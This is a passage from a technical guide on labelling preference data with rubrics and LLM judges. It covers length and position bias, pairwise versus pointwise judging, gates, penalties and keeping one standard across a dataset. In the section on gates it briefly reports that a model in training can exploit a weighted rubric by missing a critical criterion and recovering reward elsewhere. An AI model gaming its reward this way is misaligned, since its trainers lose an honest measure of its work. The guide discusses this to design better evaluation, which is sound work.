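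The rubrics did badly partly because their criteria often failed to distinguish between the answers. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, penalties were also a problem, because the points deducted from better answers offset the extra points they had earned.

The most important result on length bias, though, is in the appendix. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had judged before. They kept each excellent answer but regenerated the weaker one to be longer. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

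The paper splits the original advantage with a simple model:

before = 50 + Q + L, and after = 50 + Q − L.

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage over chance was associated with length. With length balanced, the win rate would be 57.0% under this model, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody reversed the lengths for rubric scoring, so they don't show that the two methods are equally good. But the headline result clearly overstates how much better comparison is at detecting quality apart from length.

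It would also be wrong to call all of L bias, because the regenerated answers may have contained more useful analysis. The model assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Only people took part in the reversal test, so it is unclear how much length contributed to the results for LLM judges.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) make a different case for comparison in *CriterAlign*. They keep the criteria but ask the judge which answer does better on each one. Their test set has 3,785 pairs of computer programs, each labelled with a human preference for A, B or a tie. Their main judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

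| Method | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- |
| Pointwise rubric, equal weights | 47.5% |
| Best pointwise rubric | 55.0% |
| One overall comparison, no written criteria | 60.4% |
| Pairwise verdict on each criterion, then a final comparison | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign system | 66.3% |

The lowest figure, 47.5%, is only slightly better than always answering "A", which would have scored 45.0% because people preferred A in that share of the pairs. The jump from there to 61.8% overstates the effect of pairwise judging, however, because the two methods also generate and combine their criteria differently. A closer comparison is with a pointwise version that generates criteria the same way as the pairwise method and ends with a pairwise judge. It scored 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt's wording. Asking the pairwise question on each criterion still adds at least 8 points over that version.

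In the table, comparing answers on each criterion instead of once overall adds only 1.4 points. Much of the remaining improvement comes from written guidance about what people care about, which another model extracted from separate training pairs. That guidance raised the overall judge to 64.4% without any criteria.

The order of the programs also affected the comparisons on single criteria. The judge favoured the first program in 44.4% of its verdicts and the second in 31.5%. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison with the programs swapped and discarded the roughly 34% of verdicts that changed. The judge then favoured the two programs almost equally, at 40.3% and 42.0%. Without the swap, a team would keep many verdicts that depend only on position.

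An example in the paper shows how comparing answers can bring surface features into the judgment. The user asked for a program that draws Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours, as plain text. The overall judge preferred solution A for its simplicity, while CriterAlign preferred B, partly for its coloured output. One criterion was whether the answer used colour codes effectively "if implemented", though the request hardly called for them. On another, CriterAlign gave B the advantage for letting the user change the settings while the program runs, which neither program does. B is the better program, but for a reason the paper doesn't mention. A's code, as printed, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong, so it would draw a diagonal line instead of the pattern. CriterAlign reached the right verdict partly on irrelevant grounds, which could lead it to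 prefer a broken program in another pair.

The labels in CriterAlign's test, like those in PPE, record what people chose, so higher agreement doesn't mean that a judge is less biased.

### Which protocol suits which task

Pointwise judging suits the volcano request because most of what makes a good answer can be stated as a minimum requirement. A program checks C1. For each of the other five criteria, the judge reads one answer, records its evidence and then answers yes or no. For 10,000 pairs, this takes 100,000 calls if the evidence and verdict share a call, or 200,000 if the team has the judge finalize the evidence in a separate call. The same protocol suits requests with fixed facts, required contents or a strict format. Nagl argues that rubric-based grading should also remain the default for legal exams, despite the JudgmentBench result, because a candidate can check and contest a verdict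 on a stated criterion but not a bare preference.

Pairwise judging is better when the answers will usually meet every minimum and differ in degree, as with essays, designs or two working programs. The judge should compare the answers on each criterion in both orders, with ties allowed, and the team should discard verdicts that change with the order. If an answer can gain from being long, the team should make the worse answer the longer one in some of the test pairs, as Yang and colleagues did. A team that can't include such pairs has little reason to trust a high score for pairwise judging.

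If the budget allows only two calls per pair, it is probably better for a constrained request to judge each answer alone against a short rubric. The team can then rerun a few hundred pairs with one criterion per call. If the judge passes many more answers when the criteria are together, combining them isn't worth the saving, and the first criteria to move into separate calls are those whose verdicts changed most.

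## Combining the criteria into a preference

Once the judge has recorded a verdict on every criterion, somebody still has to turn those verdicts into a label. For the volcano answers, correct verdicts look like this:

| Criterion | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1. At most 60 words | Pass | Fail |
| C2. No unexplained technical terms | Pass | Fail |
| C3. Why volcanoes erupt | Pass | Pass |
| C4. How scientists spot the warning signs | Pass | Pass |
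| C5. How old ash turns into good farmland | Fail | Pass |
| C6. Nothing contradicts the article | Pass | Pass |

If every criterion counts equally, A wins by 5/6 to 4/6. If each main point (C3 to C5) counts 3 and every other criterion counts 1, B wins by 10/12 to 9/12. If the word limit is a gate, meaning a criterion that an answer must pass to win, B can't win under any weights. Each of these rules is defensible, so the criteria alone don't determine which answer is better. If the team leaves the choice of rule to the judge, length and charm can again affect the label.

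### When a rubric supports a winner

The usual way to combine verdicts is a weighted sum like the one in OpenRS, but computed for each answer separately:

S = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the answer passes criterion k and 0 if it fails. When we subtract one answer's score from the other's, every criterion with matching verdicts cancels out. For the volcano answers this leaves

S(A) − S(B) = (w₁ + w₂ − w₅) / Σ wₖ.

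A therefore wins whenever the word-limit and technical-terms criteria together outweigh the farmland criterion. In the second weighting above, the numerator is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so B leads by one-twelfth.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the writer divided the standard into criteria. If the writer had merged C1 and C2 into a single criterion, "short and simple enough for the reader", each answer would pass four of the five criteria and the pair would tie.

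Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a stricter rule, under which a rubric supports a winner only if every permitted weighting favours it. A permitted weighting is any set of weights consistent with what the rubric declares. The rule looks at the smallest and largest values of the gap

Σ wₖxₖ

over all permitted weightings, where xₖ is +1 if criterion k favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. If both values are positive, A wins. If both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't identify a winner.

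Some pairs can be ranked without choosing specific weights. The 43-word summary from the section on writing the rubric passes all six criteria, so it beats both A and B with any positive weights.

For other pairs, the team can declare a range instead of exact weights. Suppose that in the volcano rubric no criterion may count more than one and a half times as much as any other. C1 and C2 together then always outweigh C5, and A wins. If the limit is three times instead, some permitted weightings favour A and others favour B, so the pair stays undecided.

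Pan and colleagues tested a range of weights on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on four criteria and overall. A rule that picked a winner only when no criterion favoured the other answer decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Letting each weight vary between 0.20 and 0.40 raised that to 80.5% by adding cases where three criteria favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other. When the rater had chosen an overall winner, the rule disagreed with that choice in 3.9% of the added cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases decided without weights.

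A team that can't agree on a range of weights could infer one from comparisons people have already made, but this is riskier. When the researchers inferred weights from up to four earlier comparisons per rater in another dataset, MultiPref, 16 of the 106 extra decisions (15%) contradicted the rater's overall preference. Inferred weights would also reflect any preference for longer answers in those comparisons.

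### What judges do when the criteria conflict

If the rubric doesn't rank its criteria, a judge should report a conflict between them as undecided. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges do this. A program generated answers to simple tasks, such as sums and unit conversions, and controlled whether each answer passed or failed each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word.

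In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing whether each criterion favoured answer A, answer B or neither, not the answers themselves. The instructions in the prompt were to pick a winner only if at least one criterion favoured it and none favoured the other answer, and not to add weights, priorities or a majority vote.

Six open-weight judges, with reasoning switched off, made no errors on the easy cases, which were 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and 289 equal pairs. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner that the rule didn't support between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

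Part of this was position bias. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first, both before and after the researchers swapped A and B. The six judges picked the same answer in both orders a total of 577 times, and each time it was the answer favored by the majority of the criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority.

Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. The researchers tested three models, two of them from the first group, on every possible combination of five verdicts. With reasoning on, the models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They also got all 3,402 other judgments right, so they weren't avoiding mistakes by refusing to pick winners.

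But reasoning can't recover a priority that nobody has stated. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the rule in the prompt, it never named a winner. When the prompt asked for an overall assessment and left the trade-off open, it named one in 176 of 400 judgments (44%). In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400, its answer didn't state any premise for putting some criteria ahead of others. The paper calls this "silent value completion". (The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.)

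In the volcano pair, two criteria favour A and one favours the other answer. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 66% of conflicts with that split, compared with 5% when one criterion favoured each answer and 96% when the split was four to one. When the split was uneven, every winner it named was the answer favoured by more criteria. A judge that behaved this way would probably choose A, but partly because the rubric writer happened to list C1 and C2 separately.

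A clear rule also can't correct mistaken verdicts on the criteria. One test used 23 pairs from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness pointed in different directions. Even with the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three other reasoning judges did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. All four judges applied the rule correctly to their own verdicts on the criteria, but in those cases their verdicts showed no conflict.

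The human raters didn't share an unstated rule for settling these conflicts either. On seven of the 23 pairs, they agreed on which response was better on every criterion but still chose different winners.

### When style decides the overall verdict

With ordinary answers, style can influence how a judge resolves a conflict between criteria. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall preference. The prompt gave no weights for the criteria. The questions came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark that ranks models by win rate.

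The table gives the average correlation between each criterion's scores and the overall scores for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Conciseness was one of the criteria, but it was almost unrelated to the overall result. The figure for style is harder to interpret, because a judge that prefers an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly.

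In a second experiment, which gets closer to cause and effect, Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's answers and measured how far its score fell. Making the tone sarcastic lowered the score by 96%, and compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. The edits weren't equally large, since the sarcastic version rewrote whole answers in a deliberately irritating tone. Even so, the small drop for a major factual error suggests that correctness counted for much less than its place on the list implied.

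*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same benchmark, measured how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without. For QwQ-32B, another open model, reasoning lowered it only from 60% to 52%. Scores on supposedly separate criteria also moved together, with rank correlations often above 0.93.

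Some of the unexplained variance may be random inconsistency rather than a hidden preference for style, and the analysis can't separate the two. Either is a problem for a preference dataset, because nobody could reconstruct the label from the recorded scores.

Evidence on newer judges is thinner and more mixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated the weights behind judges' overall preferences and found that Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. The newer model's weighting is better for a request with a word limit, but a team could easily use either model without knowing how it weights these criteria. Adding six important attributes to the prompt as a rubric improved accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points in four comparisons, a small but useful gain.

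*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 LLM judges of student essays and found that none showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater when both used the same marking scheme, though the paper treats the question as still open. This gives some reason to trust the verdicts on individual criteria. The judges differed much more in severity, by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The same judge should therefore score both answers in a pair, because otherwise one answer may win only because its judge was more lenient.

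### Gates

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure by passing easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model in training can exploit this by missing a critical criterion and recovering the lost reward elsewhere. The volcano rubric has the same weakness. With equal weights, a blank answer scores 3/6, only one point behind B, because it has fewer than 60 words, uses no technical terms and contradicts nothing.

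A gate stops other strengths from compensating for a failure. *CARE* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, multiplies the score by the verdict on each hard constraint:

final score = S × g₁ × g₂ × …,

where each g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With C1 as a gate, B's final score is zero whatever the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly softer version, in which the score drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more.

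A criterion makes a good gate if it can be checked reliably and if failing it breaks an explicit instruction or makes the answer unusable. C1 meets both conditions when a program does the counting. An LLM judge may be much less reliable. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot answers, and it recognised 70% of the brief ones but only 14% of the verbose ones.

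Gates are harsh near the boundary. An excellent 61-word summary loses to a mediocre 60-word one. This is defensible for "at most 60 words", especially if the text has to fit a fixed space, but it would be a poor rule for "about 60 words".

A gate also rules out one answer without showing that the other is any good. A blank answer passes C1, so it would beat B. The volcano rubric therefore needs a second gate on content, such as passing at least two of C3 to C5. The team has to set that minimum before labelling because it affects which answers pass. Requiring all three, for example, would rule out A.

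Making every criterion a gate can reject too many good answers, as *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass them all. With six checks, the figure is about 74%. The problem is easy to miss because no single check looks faulty.

In one study's main experiment, judges graded reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems, using a checklist written by a model. When a report had to pass every check, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4% on the same judge answers. However, this rule also passes any flawed report that fails only one check. Most of the wrong failures came from checks for things that the task never required, so deleting those checks is better than allowing a failure.

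For the volcano request, C6 is the next candidate to become a gate after the word limit and the content minimum, because a child may believe a false statement. The judge will sometimes get C6 wrong, though, so a person should review the pairs where C6 alone rules out an answer. C2 works better as an ordinary weighted criterion, since one borderline word shouldn't rule out a good summary.

### Penalties

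A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, such as −2 for anything that would frighten a child. *Autorubric* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both use the usual formula, which adds the weights of all the criteria that apply, divides by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The limit can hide differences between weak answers. If one answer scores −0.1 and another −0.6, both become 0 and look tied. Comparing the sums before applying the limit is a better way to choose a winner.

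Penalties can also count the same fault twice. B already fails C2 because of "magma" and "seismometers", so an extra penalty for jargon would punish it again for the same two words.

A simple alternative is to rewrite each penalty as a criterion that an answer passes if the fault is absent. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a set of science rubrics, giving each rewritten criterion the penalty's weight without the minus sign. The change adds the same amount to both answers' totals, so it can't change which one wins. C2 already has this form. A true penalty is more useful for faults that can occur several times and make the answer worse each time, such as invented facts in a long report. In a 60-word summary, a yes/no criterion is usually enough.

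### Ties and missing verdicts

A comparison can end without a winner because the two answers are equal under the rubric or because they conflict. They are equal if the judge gave both the same verdict on every criterion, in which case changing the weights won't separate them. They conflict if each leads on something and the rubric doesn't settle the trade-off. Pan and colleagues label these cases separately, and a team should too, because equal pairs may need another criterion, while conflicts need a decision about priorities. Two answers can conflict even when their scores are equal, as A and B do when C1 and C2 are merged.

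For training data, the simplest course is to leave both kinds of pair out or label them as ties. This loses few useful preferences for the volcano request, where most differences that matter are failures of a stated requirement. It loses more for essays, where many pairs would tie.

When two answers tie, asking the judge which is better overall could let style decide the label. Always choosing the shorter answer would create a bias toward short answers. If the team needs a tie-breaker, it should derive one from the request and freeze it with the rest of the rubric.

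Sometimes the judge can't assess a criterion. For example, it can't assess C6 for A if A repeats a claim from a page missing from the judge's copy of the article. *Autorubric* lets the judge record this and offers four ways to handle it: skip the criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. The choice can change the label. With equal weights, skipping C6 for A alone gives A 4/5 and B 4/6, so A wins. Scoring it as zero gives both answers 4/6, a tie.

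For a preference pair, skipping the criterion for both answers is fairer and gives A 4/5 and B 3/5. If the missing verdict is for a gate, the team should withhold the label until a person has checked it.

### Letting a program choose the winner

Once the team has settled these rules, the judge doesn't need to choose a winner at all. It can record its criterion verdicts, and a short program can do the rest:

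1. If a verdict on a gate is missing, send the pair to a person.
2. If only one answer passes every gate, it wins. If neither does, there is no winner.
3. If both pass, drop any criterion that the judge couldn't assess for one or both answers. Then compute the smallest and largest gap between the scores under the permitted weights.
4. Record A if both gaps are positive and B if both are negative. Otherwise, record "equal" if all the verdicts match and "undecided" if they don't.

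With exact weights, the smallest and largest gaps are equal. For the volcano pair, the program stops at the second step, and A wins because B is too long. If the user had set no word limit, the rubric would have no C1. A would lead only on technical terms and B only on the farmland, and the pair would stay undecided until someone declared which criterion matters more.

The program should receive yes/no verdicts, not the judge's probabilities. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that continuous scores can make equally weighted criteria count unequally. Suppose a judge typically gives 0.95 for a pass and 0.05 for a fail on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. Passing rather than failing the first then adds 0.9 to an answer's total, while passing rather than failing the second adds only 0.2.

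Computing the label with a program ensures that it follows from the recorded verdicts and the declared rule. It also lets the team test a different weighting on the pilot set without calling the judge again. It won't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Pan and colleagues compared judges that gave both criterion verdicts and a winner with judges that gave only the verdicts and left a program to pick the winner. They found no clear improvement in agreement with people on either the criteria or the winner. In a separate test of about 1,400 judgments per model, with the rule stated in the prompt, the program corrected seven of Qwen3-8B's verdicts and none of Qwen3.8-27B's.

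The case for using a program to combine the criterion verdicts is strongest when the judge doesn't reason or would otherwise give an unconstrained overall verdict. Even then, the program will count a mistaken criterion verdict like any other.

### What a missing criterion costs

Exact weights may matter less than the arithmetic suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. No method was consistently better, and the largest reported gain from reweighting was 0.27 percentage points. This is consistent with the volcano example, because weights affect only pairs whose criteria conflict, and the study compared weightings rather than gates. But it suggests that a team with limited time should spend more of it on the criteria than on the weights.

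A missing criterion is a more serious problem for a program than for a judge choosing freely. For example, consider this 14-word summary:

> Gas pushes melted rock out. Scientists watch for shaking. Old ash makes good soil.

The shorter answer passes all six criteria and A passes five, so the shorter answer wins under any positive weights. Many parents would still prefer A, which connects its ideas and reads like something written for a child. The rubric has no criterion for either quality, so the program gives A no credit for them. A rubric designed to keep judges from rewarding length can therefore reward answers that are too brief.

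An overall verdict given without a checklist isn't a reliable safeguard either. When Asgari and colleagues asked for such a verdict on the security reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had left out an important finding, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. They attribute this to the prompt, which had no instruction to check for completeness.

One open question, whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system's inventory, did help. In testing, a rubric with this question caught all the omissions that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. When a model later revised the rubric, it deleted the question as vague, and the catch rate fell to between 8% and 25%.

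That question worked because the judge could compare the report with an inventory. "Has no other serious faults" would be much riskier for the volcano rubric, since a judge could use it to mark down an answer for being plain. It is safer to add a separate field, which doesn't affect the label, where the judge records any serious fault the criteria miss. If several entries describe choppy summaries, the team can add a criterion such as "The sentences connect into a short explanation" to the next version.

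## Keeping one standard across a preference dataset

When a team adds a criterion to its rubric, the labels it has already collected still follow the old version. Even a team that never revises its rubric can't apply C1 to C6 to a whole dataset, because those criteria fit one article about volcanoes, and the next request may be for a recipe or a contract clause.

### What stays the same when requests differ

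Some rules can apply to every request in a dataset, such as "The answer obeys any length limit in the request" and "Praise for the user earns nothing unless the request calls for it." A more specific template covers a family of requests, such as "summarise this text for this reader", and leaves blanks for criteria specific to each request.

The volcano rubric fits such a template easily. The last column applies the same template to an invented request about a pension leaflet.

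| Template for summaries | Volcano article, for a seven-year-old | Pension leaflet, for a new employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays within the stated limit | At most 60 words | At most 150 words |
| Explains any technical term this reader wouldn't know | "Magma" needs an explanation | "Accrual rate" needs one, "salary" doesn't |
| Covers each main point of the text | Eruptions, warning signs, farmland | Contributions, employer's share, retirement age |
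| Contradicts nothing in the text | Checked against the article | Checked against the leaflet |

The two rubrics share little wording, but anyone can check that both follow the template. The template should also fix the gates and weights. Otherwise, a model filling in the blanks might make the word limit a gate for one summary and a minor criterion for the next.

A rubric can easily end up too general or too specific. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, compared six ways of producing a reusable rubric and measured how many of its criteria apply to a typical request. One method, AgentEval, produced four criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. On average, 82% of them applied to a given request from the dataset they were written for, and 88% to a request from a different dataset, so they captured nothing distinctive about the first one. Another method, Auto-Rubric,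 produced 20 criteria so narrow that fewer than one of them applied to a typical request. (One that it derived from a different dataset concerns a deprecated function in the text editor Neovim.)

A template avoids both problems by keeping the question the same and letting the request supply the details.

### Scores from different rubrics

Answer A passes five of the six volcano criteria, a score of 0.83. If the better of two pension summaries passes eight of the 12 criteria in its rubric, it scores 0.67. A's higher score wouldn't mean that it is the better response, since the pension criteria may be harder to meet.

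The labels can still be sound, because both answers in a pair face the same criteria and only the difference between their scores matters.

Score gaps aren't comparable across rubrics either. With equal weights, passing one more criterion adds 0.17 to a volcano summary's score and 0.08 to a pension summary's. This matters if a team uses the scores for anything besides the label. For example, keeping only the pairs whose winner scores at least 0.8 would mostly select requests with easy rubrics. Giving pairs with large gaps more weight in training would favour requests with few criteria. Comparing models by their average scores would be misleading if the models had answered different requests.

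A safer filter keeps only the pairs whose winner passes every gate. The gates come from the template, so passing them means much the same thing for every summary.

### Deriving a rubric from existing preferences

A team can write its shared rules by hand or extract them from existing human preferences, as PReMISE does. A model reads 1,000 preference pairs, lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers in each pair differ, and scores both answers on each criterion. The system then groups similar criteria and merges two of them only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. The system chose its final rubric from the 40 that had the support of at least ten original candidates.

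Some of the resulting criteria are sensible, such as including only content that addresses the request. Others show how much a dataset's habits can influence a rubric. One dataset's criteria call for comparisons in tables and labelled section headers, while another's rule out bullet points that the user didn't ask for. Under a third set, the answer should acknowledge what the user has said before doing anything else, which could reward B's opening compliment. One of the UltraFeedback criteria requires exactly three bullet points under each category, which evidently came from a particular request. A team that merged these datasets and used each one's own rubric would reward formatting in one part of its data and penalise it in another.

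PReMISE then audits a rubric on four properties:

- Are the criteria well formed, for example with only one behaviour in each?
- Do different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases give the same results?
- Does the rubric capture what people preferred?
- Can an answer score highly on a criterion's wording while defeating its purpose?

None of the six methods came first on all four, and rubrics that produced good agreement between judges were not always hard to exploit. When the system rewrote its criteria to close loopholes, the share of deliberately exploitative answers that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little loss of agreement between judges.

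To match preferences better, PReMISE drops any criterion on which the chosen answer too rarely outscores the rejected one. This raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges and two prompt formats. The gain looks smaller when compared with the results for judges given no rubric. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets when the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict.

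| Judge | No rubric | Rubric as first derived | Rubric after dropping criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

The first rubric lowered every judge's agreement with people's choices, and dropping criteria brought agreement back to little more than its original level. The table can't show whether a rubric makes judges less superficial, because the test measures agreement with those choices.

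### Can filtering import a taste for length?

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes a separate rubric for each request in a set of existing preference pairs. A language model reads the request, its answers and the label showing which answer won, then writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from explicit requirements in the request, and principles describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric in its prompt, and the system keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the label. *CDRRM* (2026) uses much the same filter.

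Liu and colleagues use the surviving rubrics to train two models with 8 billion parameters each, one that writes a rubric from the request alone and another that judges with it. Together they averaged 70.1% over a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the untrained base model prompted to do both jobs and 61.7% for the best comparable judge. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose the longer answer and praised its detail or vividness, while the trained judge checked the limit first and chose the shorter one.

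The filter can also discard good rubrics and keep bad ones. Suppose the starting data included the volcano pair, with B labeled the winner. A rubric containing C1 to C6, with the word limit as a gate, favors A, so the filter would discard it. A rubric asking for "complete coverage in an engaging tone" favors B, so the filter would keep it. Wherever a label rewards length, the filter keeps only rubrics that reproduce the mistake. The model that writes the rubrics is also shown the winner in advance, so it can choose criteria to suit that answer, much as participants in the hiring experiments chose criteria to suit a candidate. The trained rubric writer isn't shown the answers, but it can still learn a general preference from thousands of such examples.

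Many of the labels in OpenRubrics come from models rather than directly from people. Two reward models ranked the answers for the science and medical data, and the UltraFeedback labels come from an AI's scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect the biases of these models and datasets.

Human labels can also favor length. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons in one widely used set of votes. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. Some of those longer answers surely deserved to win, but a filter based on the labels can't identify them.

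The same applies when PReMISE drops criteria. Roy and colleagues give length as an example of a criterion that separates many pairs but favors the preferred answer only about half the time, so their rule would remove it. The rule might keep length in a dataset where the longer answer is preferred 70% of the time.

Results from models trained with OpenRubrics are mixed. Liu and colleagues used their judge's preferences to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose by 13.5 points, but by only 5.1 with the benchmark's correction for length. Training on preferences from Skywork, an ordinary reward model, gave similar gains of 11.3 and 5.3, so the rubrics brought no clear advantage on length there. On Arena-Hard, the model trained with rubrics gained 1.6 points without a correction for style and 10.3 with one, while the Skywork version gained 3.8 and 7.5. Hu and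 colleagues showed that such corrections can also remove deserved credit.

A team that uses such a filter should therefore read a sample of the rubrics the filter rejects. If a rejected rubric follows the request closely, the label is probably wrong, and the pair should be relabelled.

### Running the labelling

Once the pilot is over, the labelling run itself needs a procedure that keeps the standard fixed and shows when it has moved.

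1. Freeze the shared rules, the templates and the instructions for filling them in, all under one version number.
2. Pin the judge. This means fixing the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the software that calls the model. A general model name may point to a newer model halfway through the run, so use a dated version if the provider offers one.
3. Mix control pairs into the run. Some are repeats of earlier pairs, and people have labelled others under the same rubric.
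4. Log every verdict on every criterion, including the ones that the software couldn't read.
5. If anything changes, relabel the earlier pairs.

The repeats work best as a fixed set, judged at regular intervals. For example, the team might have the judge compare the same 100 pairs at the start and again after every 2,000 labels. If the judge normally changes its verdict on about five of them and one day changes 15, the model or the prompt has probably changed, and the team should stop the run until it finds the cause.

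People who label pairs should apply the frozen rubric criterion by criterion, because an overall preference could bring in their own taste for length. They should not see the judge's verdicts, and none of their pairs should come from the pilot set. The team should randomise the order of the answers in each pair. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because it always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect.

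### When the rubric changes after 6,000 labels

Suppose a team planning to collect 10,000 labels finds a fault in its rubric after 6,000 and revises it. If the revision would flip 8% of the existing labels and the team continues without relabeling them, 480 labels in the finished dataset will conflict with the revised rubric.

That is under 5% of the total, but the 480 are unlikely to be a random sample. If version 1 left greetings out of the word count and version 2 includes them, the old labels will be wrong mainly for answers that a greeting pushed over the limit. Training on those labels would bias a model slightly but consistently towards greetings.

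The team can't pick out the 480 without checking all 6,000, though a good log makes this cheaper. The cost depends on what changed:

- New weights or gates need no model calls. The program recomputes the labels from the logged verdicts. A new rule for counting words is almost as cheap.
- A reworded criterion needs two calls per pair, or 12,000, if the judge checks each criterion in a separate call. If the criteria share a prompt, the new wording may affect the other verdicts too, so the judge has to repeat them all.
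- A new judge or a new shared prompt affects everything. With five criteria in separate calls, that is 60,000 calls.

Before paying for the full relabelling, the team can relabel a random sample with the revised rubric. If 8% of 300 labels flip, the share that would flip across the whole dataset is probably between about 5% and 11%. The sample shows roughly how many labels are affected, but not which ones in the rest of the dataset. A team that can't afford to relabel everything should drop the old labels or publish the two versions separately, rather than mix them under one name.

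Some of the verdicts in that sample would have flipped even without the revision, so the team should also judge the same 300 pairs again under the old version.

### How much a pinned judge still varies

Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and expect the same judgment every time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge compared the answers of up to ten models with fixed reference answers and repeated every comparison ten times.

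The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. Among comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%. These figures imply that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight, and that many of those verdicts were close to random. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on the first benchmark, while the least stable judge reached 9.7%. Ayyagari doesn't establish the causes, and other platforms may behave differently.

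The variation barely affected Gemini's ranking of the models. The same models filled the top places in all ten runs, however many places one counts. That is less reassuring for a preference dataset, because the developer uses the individual labels. Random flips add noise to the labels on pairs where the answers are close.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge for published leaderboards. Most verdicts never change, so running a whole dataset five times would often waste compute. It is more efficient to repeat only the pairs that a single criterion decided. If the verdict on that criterion keeps changing, the accurate label is "undecided".

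In Ayyagari's pilot, the software failed to extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's free-text replies, and the full study required the judges to answer in a fixed format instead. Dropping unreadable replies may remove one kind of pair more often than others, so teams have good reason to log them.

### When the wording or the model changes

Small changes to a prompt add to this variation. JudgeSense measures how much by giving 25 judges the same items under two instructions that ask for the same thing. One instruction asks whether a statement is factually correct, for example, and the other asks whether it is accurate. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency, Bellibatlu and colleagues had each judge repeat every prompt unchanged and computed

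effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats.

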